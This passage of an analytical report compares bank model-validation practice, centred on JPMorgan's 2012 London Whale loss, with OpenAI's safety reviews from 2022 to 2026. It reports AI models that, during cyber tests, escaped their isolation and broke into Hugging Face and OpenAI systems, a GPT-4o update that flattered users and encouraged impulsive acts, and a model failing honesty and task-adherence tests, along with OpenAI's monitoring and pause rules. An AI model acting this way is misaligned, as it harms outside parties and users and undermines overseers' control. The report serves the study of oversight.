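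In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would reduce the number of organizations covered from 31 to five, according to *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards*, a law firm's article on Mondaq. The OCC criticized the standards' "extreme prescriptiveness" and argued that only the largest and most complex banks posed enough risk to justify the burden. It said other banks could design arrangements that suited them better, and their employees could spend more time on strategy. The OCC would still be able to apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex operations, but said it would do so only in extraordinary circumstances. Comments closed on March 2, 2026, and the $50 billion threshold applies unless the OCC adopts the change in a final rule.

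Like the end of the qualitative objection and the new model guidance of April 2026, the proposal is a further retreat from the methods that helped give reviewers their standing. But banks may not dismantle their teams. *The Model Has Changed*, a paper by Boyadjiev, Pleune and Kong for the consulting firm Protiviti, advises banks with more than $30 billion in assets to expect to fine-tune their practices after the April revision, not overhaul them. Protiviti sells advice on model risk, so it benefits if banks keep spending money on it. Its expectation is still plausible, because a bank that has already hired and trained validators has less to gain from the looser guidance than one that would have had to build a team.

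### Missing figures on teams and rejections

There are few reliable public figures on the size or cost of validation teams, and banks and regulators don't routinely publish how many models validators reject or approve with conditions. An outsider therefore can't distinguish a bank whose validators reject one model in ten from one whose validators have never rejected any.

The consulting firm McKinsey reviewed the 2011 guidance's first ten years and reported that most banks had put their validators in a central unit, while they varied more in where they put the developers. Risk departments were hiring former bankers from the business side to check models that relied on expert judgment, and audit departments were hiring model developers. Such hiring was one way to get reviewers who knew enough to challenge the people they reviewed.

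Some banks had also settled what developers must submit and how long validation should take. Occasionally developers and validators had signed a service-level agreement, a kind of internal contract. Such an agreement can keep a reviewer's ten days from being cut to three because a launch date has moved. It can also work against the reviewer if people come to treat the deadline as the date of approval. An AI company that copied the idea would need to state that a model can't be released before its review is finished, even if the deadline has passed.

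McKinsey also described a faster approach in which a bank lightly validates an early version of a model and restricts its use to a market test. This kind of conditional approval suggests that a rejection rate would leave out much of what validators do, since they may limit how a model is used without rejecting it.

### Whether a stronger risk function reduces losses

The best available evidence concerns risk functions as a whole. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1995 to 2010. These companies held 78% of US banking system assets at the end of 2007.

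"Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk" builds an index for each company and year from six facts in public filings. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average. The index is a reasonable measure of standing, although a well-paid risk officer can still be routinely overruled.

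Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with tail risk, their term for a company's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in the following year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Across companies, an index one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies) went with tail risk 5.4% lower, or about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Within the same company over time, it went with tail risk 13.2% lower, or about 4.1%.

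The relationship also held in the financial crisis. Each standard deviation increase in a company's index in 2005 and 2006 was associated with about 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Companies with a higher index also had fewer bad loans and better returns. Ellul and Yerramilli warned against taking the sizes of the crisis effects too literally, because the comparison couldn't account for all the differences between the companies.

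A cautious company may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officer may get credit for the effects of the company's caution. Following the same company over time solves this problem if its caution never changes, but after a scare, a company may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year.

To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each company's index from how much *other* companies of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A change in a company's own appetite for risk can't easily affect that number, and the companies with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk. The method assumes that the other companies' changes had no other connection to a company's later risk. It is also somewhat weak statistically over the longer period, with a test value of 9.24, while economists usually want at least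 10. A further test, which allowed past risk to influence current controls, also linked stronger controls to lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in appetite for risk could not explain the whole relationship, and that both explanations were probably partly true.

The study offers weaker evidence on which kind of standing matters. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with the quality of the board's risk committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with the chief risk officer's relative pay. In the analysis that followed companies over the full period, neither measure alone had a statistically significant relationship with tail risk. The index also does not record whether the chief risk officer reports to the board or to the chief executive, so it can't be used to determine which is better. The crisis results give some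 support to the idea that a reviewer needs directors who meet often and understand the subject.

It is also unclear how the stronger risk functions helped. If they had been blocking dangerous business, we would expect these companies to have held fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found this pattern at first, but it lost statistical significance once they allowed for a more complicated effect of company size. They also considered whether banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with the trading desks. Their overall results suggest that this isn't true of the average bank, but it may be true of some.

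Pressure from regulators also doesn't fully explain the rise in risk officers' standing. In 1994, 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. The share with a risk officer among the five best-paid executives rose from 11% in 1994 to 43.5% in 2009. Both increases came before the 2011 guidance and the annual review of capital plans. Later pressure from regulators did not prevent every failure. Boyadjiev and colleagues note that regulators identified weak models of interest rate risk as a key contributor to the banking stress of 2023.

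Bad experience alone does not seem to have been enough, either. The companies with the highest tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions than the others over the following decade, and they did not strengthen them faster. The largest yearly rise in the index came in 2000 and was spread across the industry. Ellul and Yerramilli suggest that it may have been a response partly to the crisis and partly to a 1999 law that let banks into riskier kinds of business. If AI developers behave like these banks, a serious incident at one company may not lead it to give its reviewers more power.

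## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss: a validation unit that approved a flawed model

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's validators approved a new risk model for a trading unit that had gone over its risk limit. The model cut the unit's reported risk by about half, and the unit later lost more than $6 billion. The validators worked outside the trading unit, which needed their approval to use the model. The regulators had published their guidance on effective challenge nine months before the approval.

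A task force of JPMorgan managers published the bank's long report on the loss in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its own, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March.

### A trading unit over its limit

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Bruno Iksil, who traded them in London, took positions so large that people in the market called him the London Whale.

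JPMorgan limited the portfolio's risk partly through value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. If the one-day VaR is $100 million at the 95% level, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20.

*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a business-school case study (Metrick, 2019), reports that the investment office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row that January. The Senate subcommittee found that the office's positions had also pushed the whole bank over a $125 million limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved an increase to $140 million until January 31. Those who requested the increase mentioned that a better model was on its way.

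A mathematician in the investment office had been working on this model since 2011. He had never built a VaR model before, and he reported to a trader who thought the existing one overstated the risk. The bank's validation unit, the Model Review Group, received the formal proposal in late November. On January 23 the trader emailed the mathematician to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", according to Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The task force found some evidence that this pressure sped up the group's review and may have made the group more willing to overlook flaws. AI companies have also cut their safety testers' time before a launch.

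The group let the investment office start using the model on January 30. In April, JPMorgan told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and changed the figure to $129 million.

### What was wrong with the model

The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data between them by hand. The validators noted that this process was prone to error, but they did not find the worst error, which the bank discovered only after it had dropped the model.

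That error was in a formula for the relative change in a rate. The mathematician had meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate that reflects a company's risk of default rises from 2% to 3%, the change is one percentage point and the average is 2.5%, so the relative change should be 40%. Dividing by the sum, 5%, gives only 20%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the formula halved every change it was applied to and made the market look much calmer than it was.

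The task force concluded that the formula error had probably lowered the VaR by an unknown amount. It could not tell whether the error affected every contract, and the new method was also meant to produce lower estimates, so the error may not account for the whole halving of the reported VaR. Another flaw also lowered the VaR. Some contracts traded so rarely that the model used the same price for several days running, as if they carried no risk on those days.

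The validators did little back-testing. They compared the model's estimates with actual profits and losses on only some of the trading days in a two-month period, because the investment office said it lacked the data for more. A test this short can miss a large error. Over 20 days, for example, losses should exceed a sound 95% VaR about once. If the model reported half the true VaR and daily results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed its estimate about four times on average, but there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of two or fewer, which would not look very alarming.

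The validators also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate. Comparison with other models was one of the three checks that the OCC had recommended in 2000, and it would have taken little work here because the old model was still running. The validators would then have had to ask why the estimate had fallen so far for the same positions, although the comparison would not have shown which model was right.

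### An approval with a condition that nobody enforced

The Model Review Group responded to the problem with the spreadsheets by approving the model with an action plan that required the investment office to automate the calculation. The task force found that the group had no basis for thinking the office could do this on the planned schedule. Neither the group nor the office's own risk managers checked whether the office had done so, and it never did. The mathematician kept running the model himself, and the formulas and code changed frequently.

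This was much weaker than a hold. If the group had withheld approval until the automation was complete, the traders would have had a reason to finish it quickly. Instead, they got the lower VaR at once and would have gained nothing more by finishing the work. The group would have had to notice the missed commitment and then withdraw a model already in daily use, which is harder than refusing to approve it initially.

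A condition can still work after approval if missing it has an automatic consequence. For example, the validators could have let the investment office use the new model for 30 days while the office's VaR limit still applied to the higher of the old and new models' estimates. If the automation wasn't finished by then, the approval would have expired and the office would have gone back to the old model. An AI developer could apply the same rule to a model that launches before all of its safeguards are ready.

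### Whether a correct estimate would have prevented the loss

The Senate subcommittee concluded that the new model had ended the breach of the limit and allowed the investment office to take on much more risk. The face value of the credit portfolio's contracts grew from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. By the end of 2012, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

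But a correct VaR might not have stopped the traders. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The office exceeded its limit on losses under stressed market conditions for seven weeks, and the bank reported this breach to the OCC, according to Dolfing (2024). If managers were willing to tolerate that, they might have raised the VaR limit again. A refusal from the validators would at least have forced someone senior to decide whether to raise it.

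The OCC also didn't offer much protection. The subcommittee criticized it for failing to investigate the breaches or question a model change that sharply cut the reported risk.

### The three conditions of effective challenge

Under the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Of these, the validators' incentives look like the least serious problem. JPMorgan called the Model Review Group "independent" in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a presentation about the losses, and neither report found that its members' pay depended on the portfolio. The conflict of interest was in the investment office, where the person who built and ran the model reported to a trader who wanted lower estimates, which made an outside check more important.

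The validators showed mixed competence. They could assess the mathematics and saw the risk in copying data by hand. But the task force found that they had not been rigorous enough, and had concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the investment office. The spreadsheet contained a different formula from the method they reviewed. If someone else had rebuilt even part of the spreadsheet from scratch, they might have exposed the error.

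Influence was the clearest failure. The group had the formal authority to block the model and knew of a serious weakness, yet it approved the model on a promise from the investment office and didn't check whether the office had kept it. The email doesn't prove that pressure caused this, but the traders evidently thought they could get the group to review the model faster, and the task force thought they had probably had some success.

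### The bank's account and the Senate's

In its 2012 presentation, JPMorgan called the investment office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems "poor". Its task force later criticized the office's managers, its risk staff and the validators, but treated the model mainly as a badly built and badly reviewed attempt at a better estimate. The Senate subcommittee was more suspicious and saw the change as part of a pattern in which the bank disregarded or attacked measures that showed too much risk. It recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk.

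Both accounts could be partly right. The trader may have sincerely believed that the old model was too cautious, but he also stood to gain if the validators agreed. A validator can't determine motive, but the subcommittee's recommendation makes sense either way, because a model whose results suit the people proposing it deserves a closer look. A new safety test at an AI company would deserve the same scrutiny if it suddenly turned a failing model into a passing one.

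The subcommittee also faulted JPMorgan for not telling investors about the change of model when it reported the lower VaR in April. Douglas Braunstein, then the chief financial officer, had told the securities regulator that the bank had no duty to disclose the change earlier because it was "interim" and the bank had reversed it before filing its quarterly report in May (Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure*).

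The bank's account may deserve less weight where it concerns senior people. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force described its views on Dimon as consistent with his own conclusions about himself. A separate committee of directors, with its own lawyers and expert adviser, agreed with the substance of the report, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors. In its account of the validators, however, the bank was admitting faults in its own controls, which it had little reason to exaggerate.

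### Penalties and a larger validation team

In September and October 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay US and British regulators about $1.02 billion, including $300 million to the OCC. The total was about a sixth of the trading loss and less than 5% of the bank's record 2012 profit of $21.3 billion. The penalties covered problems beyond the model, including failures to supervise the traders and to report their losses properly.

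The bank also replaced the managers responsible for the losses and took back as much pay as its rules allowed from those most directly involved. The board cut Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, half his pay for 2011, and cited both the bank's strong performance and his responsibility for the losses.

Some other changes gave reviewers better access to the board. The directors' risk committee was to receive more systematic reports on model approvals and on how managers responded to large breaches of limits. The bank could no longer hire or fire its chief risk officer without the committee's agreement, and it had to consult the committee on the officer's pay. The directors also wanted more risk experts in internal audit and more regular audits of the risk function itself. Such audits would have been useful in 2012, when a simple check would have shown that the investment office had broken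 its promise to automate its spreadsheets.

The validation unit also gained staff. A January 2013 Federal Reserve order required JPMorgan to strengthen its model-risk department, and Business Insider reported that the number of people hired to validate models "skyrocketed". Some traders moved into validation jobs, which probably made the validators more competent, since the traders knew how a trading desk uses its models.

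In June 2019 the Federal Reserve lifted the order. That same month, JPMorgan cut more than 20 executive directors, a middle-management rank, from the group. They made up less than 5% of the group, so it must have had more than 400 people, and the cuts were too small to undo its earlier growth. JPMorgan had been preparing the cuts for a couple of months, and Business Insider could not determine the reason.

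The evidence that the validators were short of time in January 2012 is stronger than the evidence that they were short of people. The task force described the pressure to finish and found that the investment office had given the mathematician too little support and the model too few technical resources. The main sign that the validators themselves were short-staffed is that the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to strengthen their department, which then grew so much.

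The validators had the right to refuse the model. They let the traders start using it on January 30, the day before the temporary increase in the bank's limit was due to expire. If they had asked for another month to rebuild the spreadsheets and collect more data, the traders would have had to cut their positions or ask Dimon for another extension. The authority to approve models did not give the validators that month, or enough staff to do the work faster.

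## OpenAI from 2022 to 2025: reviews bypassed, shortened and overruled

OpenAI's safety reviews have failed in more varied ways than JPMorgan's model validation, which at least had to happen before traders used their new risk model. In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's unreleased frontier model, on real users before a safety board shared by the two companies had approved it. In 2024 OpenAI compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. In 2025 some expert testers felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it.

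Giving the reviewers a veto would not have fixed all of this, because a veto does not help reviewers whom nobody consults and does little for those who have had no time to work out whether to use it.

### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI develops its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft builds them into its own products. In 2021 the companies set up a review process under a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a statement for the UK government. A model that reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on needed a review before its first release or its later use in products. Staff prepared detailed documents for the board on the risks they had found and what they had done about them, including the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then ran its own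 safety review of each product. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

A joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI reviewers has one clear advantage over an internal committee, which is that neither company's reviewers depend on the other's managers for promotions. But both companies stood to earn money from a launch, so the board was less independent than a bank examiner would be.

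Outsiders also could not easily tell how much power the board had. In July 2024 OpenAI told a group of senators that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", which sounds like a release gate. Warren and Trahan (2024), a US senator and a member of the House of Representatives, quoted this in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Three years after the companies had set up the process, the two lawmakers asked what the threshold was, how the board made decisions, who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule the veto.

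### The GPT-4 test in India

Warren and Trahan also raised an incident that The New York Times had reported that June. In 2022, a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine ran GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, but reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pressed the company.

The New Yorker published a longer account in April 2026, which Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes. According to this account, Microsoft ran the test without clearance and against OpenAI's advice, and Bing users did not know they were trying GPT-4. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, which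 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from staff below the leadership.

This is all consistent with Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4, because the review could have finished after the test began. Someone at Microsoft may also not have considered a small trial in one country a release. But the trial exposed members of the public to the model, and the board existed to examine models before that happened.

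The board could not enforce its own approval requirement. Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, so it could start the test whether or not the board had met, and a veto would have made no difference. The board needed a technical or administrative control that kept the model away from outside users until someone had recorded an approval. Even the simple audit check that the OCC recommended to banks in 2000 would have shown that GPT-4 was answering Bing searches without the board's approval.

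### Disputes over what the board had approved

OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the safety board had decided. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders. Wrongly reporting an approval removes the directors' reason to ask more questions, even if nothing is released without approval.

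The other dispute, over GPT-4 Turbo (a later version of GPT-4), involves sworn testimony. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. The court saw her video deposition in the spring of 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

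Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had described the same episode in a memo to the independent directors before they fired Altman in November 2023. Sutskever said under oath in October 2025 that his information had come from Murati and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, so his memo is not really independent evidence.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than either of them, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. A lawyer's contention is not evidence, and Musk owns a company that competes with OpenAI. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, assumed that Molo could prove the facts and testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

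Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman misreported what the lawyers thought, but it does not show whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review or eventually got one. OpenAI publicly answered questions about its safety practices in general terms. In a July 2024 letter to senators, almost two years before the trial, its chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" (quoted by NDTV).

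There may have been a reasonable argument for an exemption. A company that had to put every small revision of a model through a full review would release very little, and a capability threshold doesn't settle how to handle a new version that is about as capable as the last. The OCC was stricter with banks in 2000 and wanted every change reviewed. Whatever the rule, the reviewers should apply it. If the executive who wants the launch relays the lawyers' opinion by word of mouth, a single misunderstanding or lie can let a model skip review. A written exemption sent directly from the lawyers to the safety board would have prevented this dispute.

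### What reached OpenAI's directors

A reviewer who takes an objection to the directors relies on them to understand the situation and have some control over it. OpenAI's directors in 2022 and 2023 often lacked the information they needed. Toner testified that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

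The directors also turned out to have less control than they had on paper. They fired Altman in November 2023, partly because they no longer trusted him. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and he returned within days under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed (Fortune, 2024).

The directors were not trying to block a particular release, so this does not show what would happen if an AI company's board refused one. Employees might well have accepted a three-week delay to a product. Still, a safety reviewer at OpenAI in 2024 would have known that the directors had fired the chief executive, the strongest action they could take against him, and that most of them had then lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team studying the risks of highly capable AI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the safety experience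 of the old ones.

### GPT-4o and a week of safety tests

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 was the first big test of its Preparedness Framework, the policy on dangerous capabilities it had adopted the year before. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a July 2024 article also carried by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

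They spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had recently dropped contract terms under which, according to Warren and Trahan, departing employees could lose all their vested equity for criticizing the company. People with that much money at stake tend to keep quiet, so the public record of objections inside OpenAI before mid-2024 is probably incomplete.

OpenAI has a stronger defense than the party invitation suggests. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for a few weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Outsiders had also looked at earlier versions of the model. OpenAI says that more than 70 external experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks, and that it used their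 findings to build further tests. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI also held back some of the model's multimedia features at first to continue its safety work.

The best part of the plan was a fallback. In April the team's representative, expecting a tight schedule, agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A fallback makes it much easier to object, because a reviewer can ask the company to launch a slightly worse model on the same day instead of canceling the launch. Other developers could copy this with little extra work if they already test their models at several points in training.

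But a fallback is most useful when the result is clear. Suppose the tests take five days and on the fifth, one gives a puzzling result, perhaps because a group of evaluators did surprisingly well at a dangerous biology task. Repeating the test would take another five days, which is possible if the team has two weeks. If it has only one, it must either treat an unclear result as a pass or ask the leadership to give up the better model over something that may be noise. That request is uncomfortable to make after invitations to the launch party have gone out.

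The preparedness team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reads the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have only a limited period to analyze them. The testers and the committee meant to question their results therefore both had less time than they would have liked, for the same reason. A second review adds less protection when it is rushed too, since a committee with a day to read a scorecard will mostly have to trust the team that wrote it.

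Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post's article doesn't describe any dangerous capability that the tests missed. The episode is therefore evidence about the process but doesn't show that the rush harmed anyone. The preparedness representative defended the tests but still concluded, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

Other former employees saw the week as part of a pattern. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control much more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That September, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had also "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He had resigned in February 2024 after three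 years at the company, before the GPT-4o tests, so his testimony is better evidence about the earlier period.

Saunders also gave a reason to worry about future rushed tests. OpenAI had just announced o1, a model that could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A rushed test is fairly harmless if the model turns out to be far from any dangerous capability, but each generation of models is less likely to be that far away.

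In May 2024, the reviewers needed a rule barring the launch until they had finished. The managers who wanted to launch would then have had a reason to give them the model earlier.

### An update that flattered its users

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Another, which reached all ChatGPT users on April 25, made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released. The account is the company's own, but it is easier to believe than a denial would be because it does not flatter the company.

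OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made other changes, such as improving how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

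Before release, the update went through several kinds of review:

- Automated tests measured its abilities in subjects such as math and coding, along with its personality and general usefulness.
- Safety evaluations checked for serious dangers, mostly ones involving a user who meant harm.
- Experienced staff talked with the model at length to see how it felt, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".
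- A small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to the old and new versions.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, and it chose to launch.

### Why the testers' objection lost

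Of these kinds of review, only the safety evaluations, which OpenAI describes as "blocking", could stop a launch by rule. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. The testers' impressions had no defined weight. They were considered in a general discussion alongside measured gains, where a feeling that something is slightly off will nearly always count for less than data showing that users are happier.

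The graph was also weaker evidence than it appeared. The A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, among other measures, and the update's training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups. A good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked, not that the new behavior was good for people. Most people don't report a compliment as a fault.

In a hypothetical test, 1,000 users compare the two versions, and 20 of them describe an impulsive plan, such as quitting a job in anger. The old version suggests waiting a day, and the new one praises the plan. If most of the 20 prefer the praise, the test counts the bad advice in the update's favor. Even if all 20 prefer the old version, they change the overall score by only two percentage points, which a general improvement in friendliness could easily hide. An expert who reads the 20 conversations would see the problem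 in either case.

OpenAI's decision was somewhat defensible, however. OpenAI reports that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. It is also unclear how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. If they disliked something about every update, their unease in April was only weak evidence of a problem.

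Those are good reasons not to cancel an update over a vague complaint, but OpenAI could have briefly delayed it. Staff could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written a few hundred similar prompts, and compared the two versions, which might have taken a week. Doing this for all five earlier updates would have added about five weeks of delay over nearly a year. Nothing in the company's account suggests this update was urgent.

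OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers. A developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download. Ordinary users also notice flattery and talk about it within hours, whereas a model that had become slightly more willing to deceive people might have stayed in use for months.

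### The promise to block launches

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat behavior problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a release. It committed to doing this based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else.

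The first of these promises addresses what went wrong by giving objections that aren't backed by measurements a formal place in the decision. A tester who feels uneasy no longer has to prove there is a problem before OpenAI can delay a release. The new test for sycophancy will catch the next sycophantic update but probably not other unexpected problems, which OpenAI will again depend on people to notice.

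OpenAI wrote that it would "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", but it didn't say which person or committee would give the approval, or how much concern among the testers would be enough to withhold it. In April 2025 the company heard the testers' objection and weighed it against the numbers. Under the new policy, the same managers could reach the same result again unless an objection automatically delays the launch. For example, if two of ten testers report that something is wrong, the update could wait until someone outside the product team has investigated, and an executive who wanted to launch sooner would have to sign a written explanation.

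## OpenAI in 2026: one model delayed and another cancelled

In 2026 OpenAI held back two frontier models over safety. In August it slowed work on Astra, which it thought might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It released the model in early September with stronger safeguards. Later that month it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in tests of honesty and of keeping to its assigned task. OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to let problems like these block a launch, and here it kept that promise. It is much less clear whether its safety reviewers could have stopped either model if its executives had wanted to go ahead.

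### Who decides on a release

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still calls the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches Critical needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

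The Safety Advisory Group studies the test reports most closely, but it can only advise OpenAI's leaders, who decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop a release, though its directors depend on others to tell them what the results mean.

The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although the company says it would first confirm that the risks had changed. A competitor's reckless release could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken the rule a reviewer is relying on to object to a launch.

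In May 2026 OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this record. Outsiders with access to both could check whether OpenAI's leaders had followed the group's advice, but OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish the recommendations.

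The framework does make it a little harder to rewrite the rules when they get in the way of a launch. Executives, the Safety Advisory Group and the head of safety systems can all propose changes, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. The company has to present any material change to the Safety and Security Committee and publish it with the reasons within 30 days. But the committee receives these changes "for oversight", which is vaguer than a right to reject them.

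### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was already slowing some of its research before it had worrying results for Astra. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. They were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk, and they got around the controls meant to isolate them. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

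A gate before public release could not have prevented this, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The company had to put controls on the research itself. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused any use of frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

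OpenAI previously monitored mainly internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

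This rule lets staff stop work and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Suppose an alert arrives at 2:00 a.m. about a model that may be using a stolen password. If the staff on duty are still unsure at 2:30, they should stop the run, without having to prove that the password is stolen. The rule covers research activity, not launches. A reviewer with the same power over a launch would be in a much stronger position than one who has to persuade an executive.

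The arrangement is also expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's use adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of that use. It also wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Why OpenAI slowed Astra

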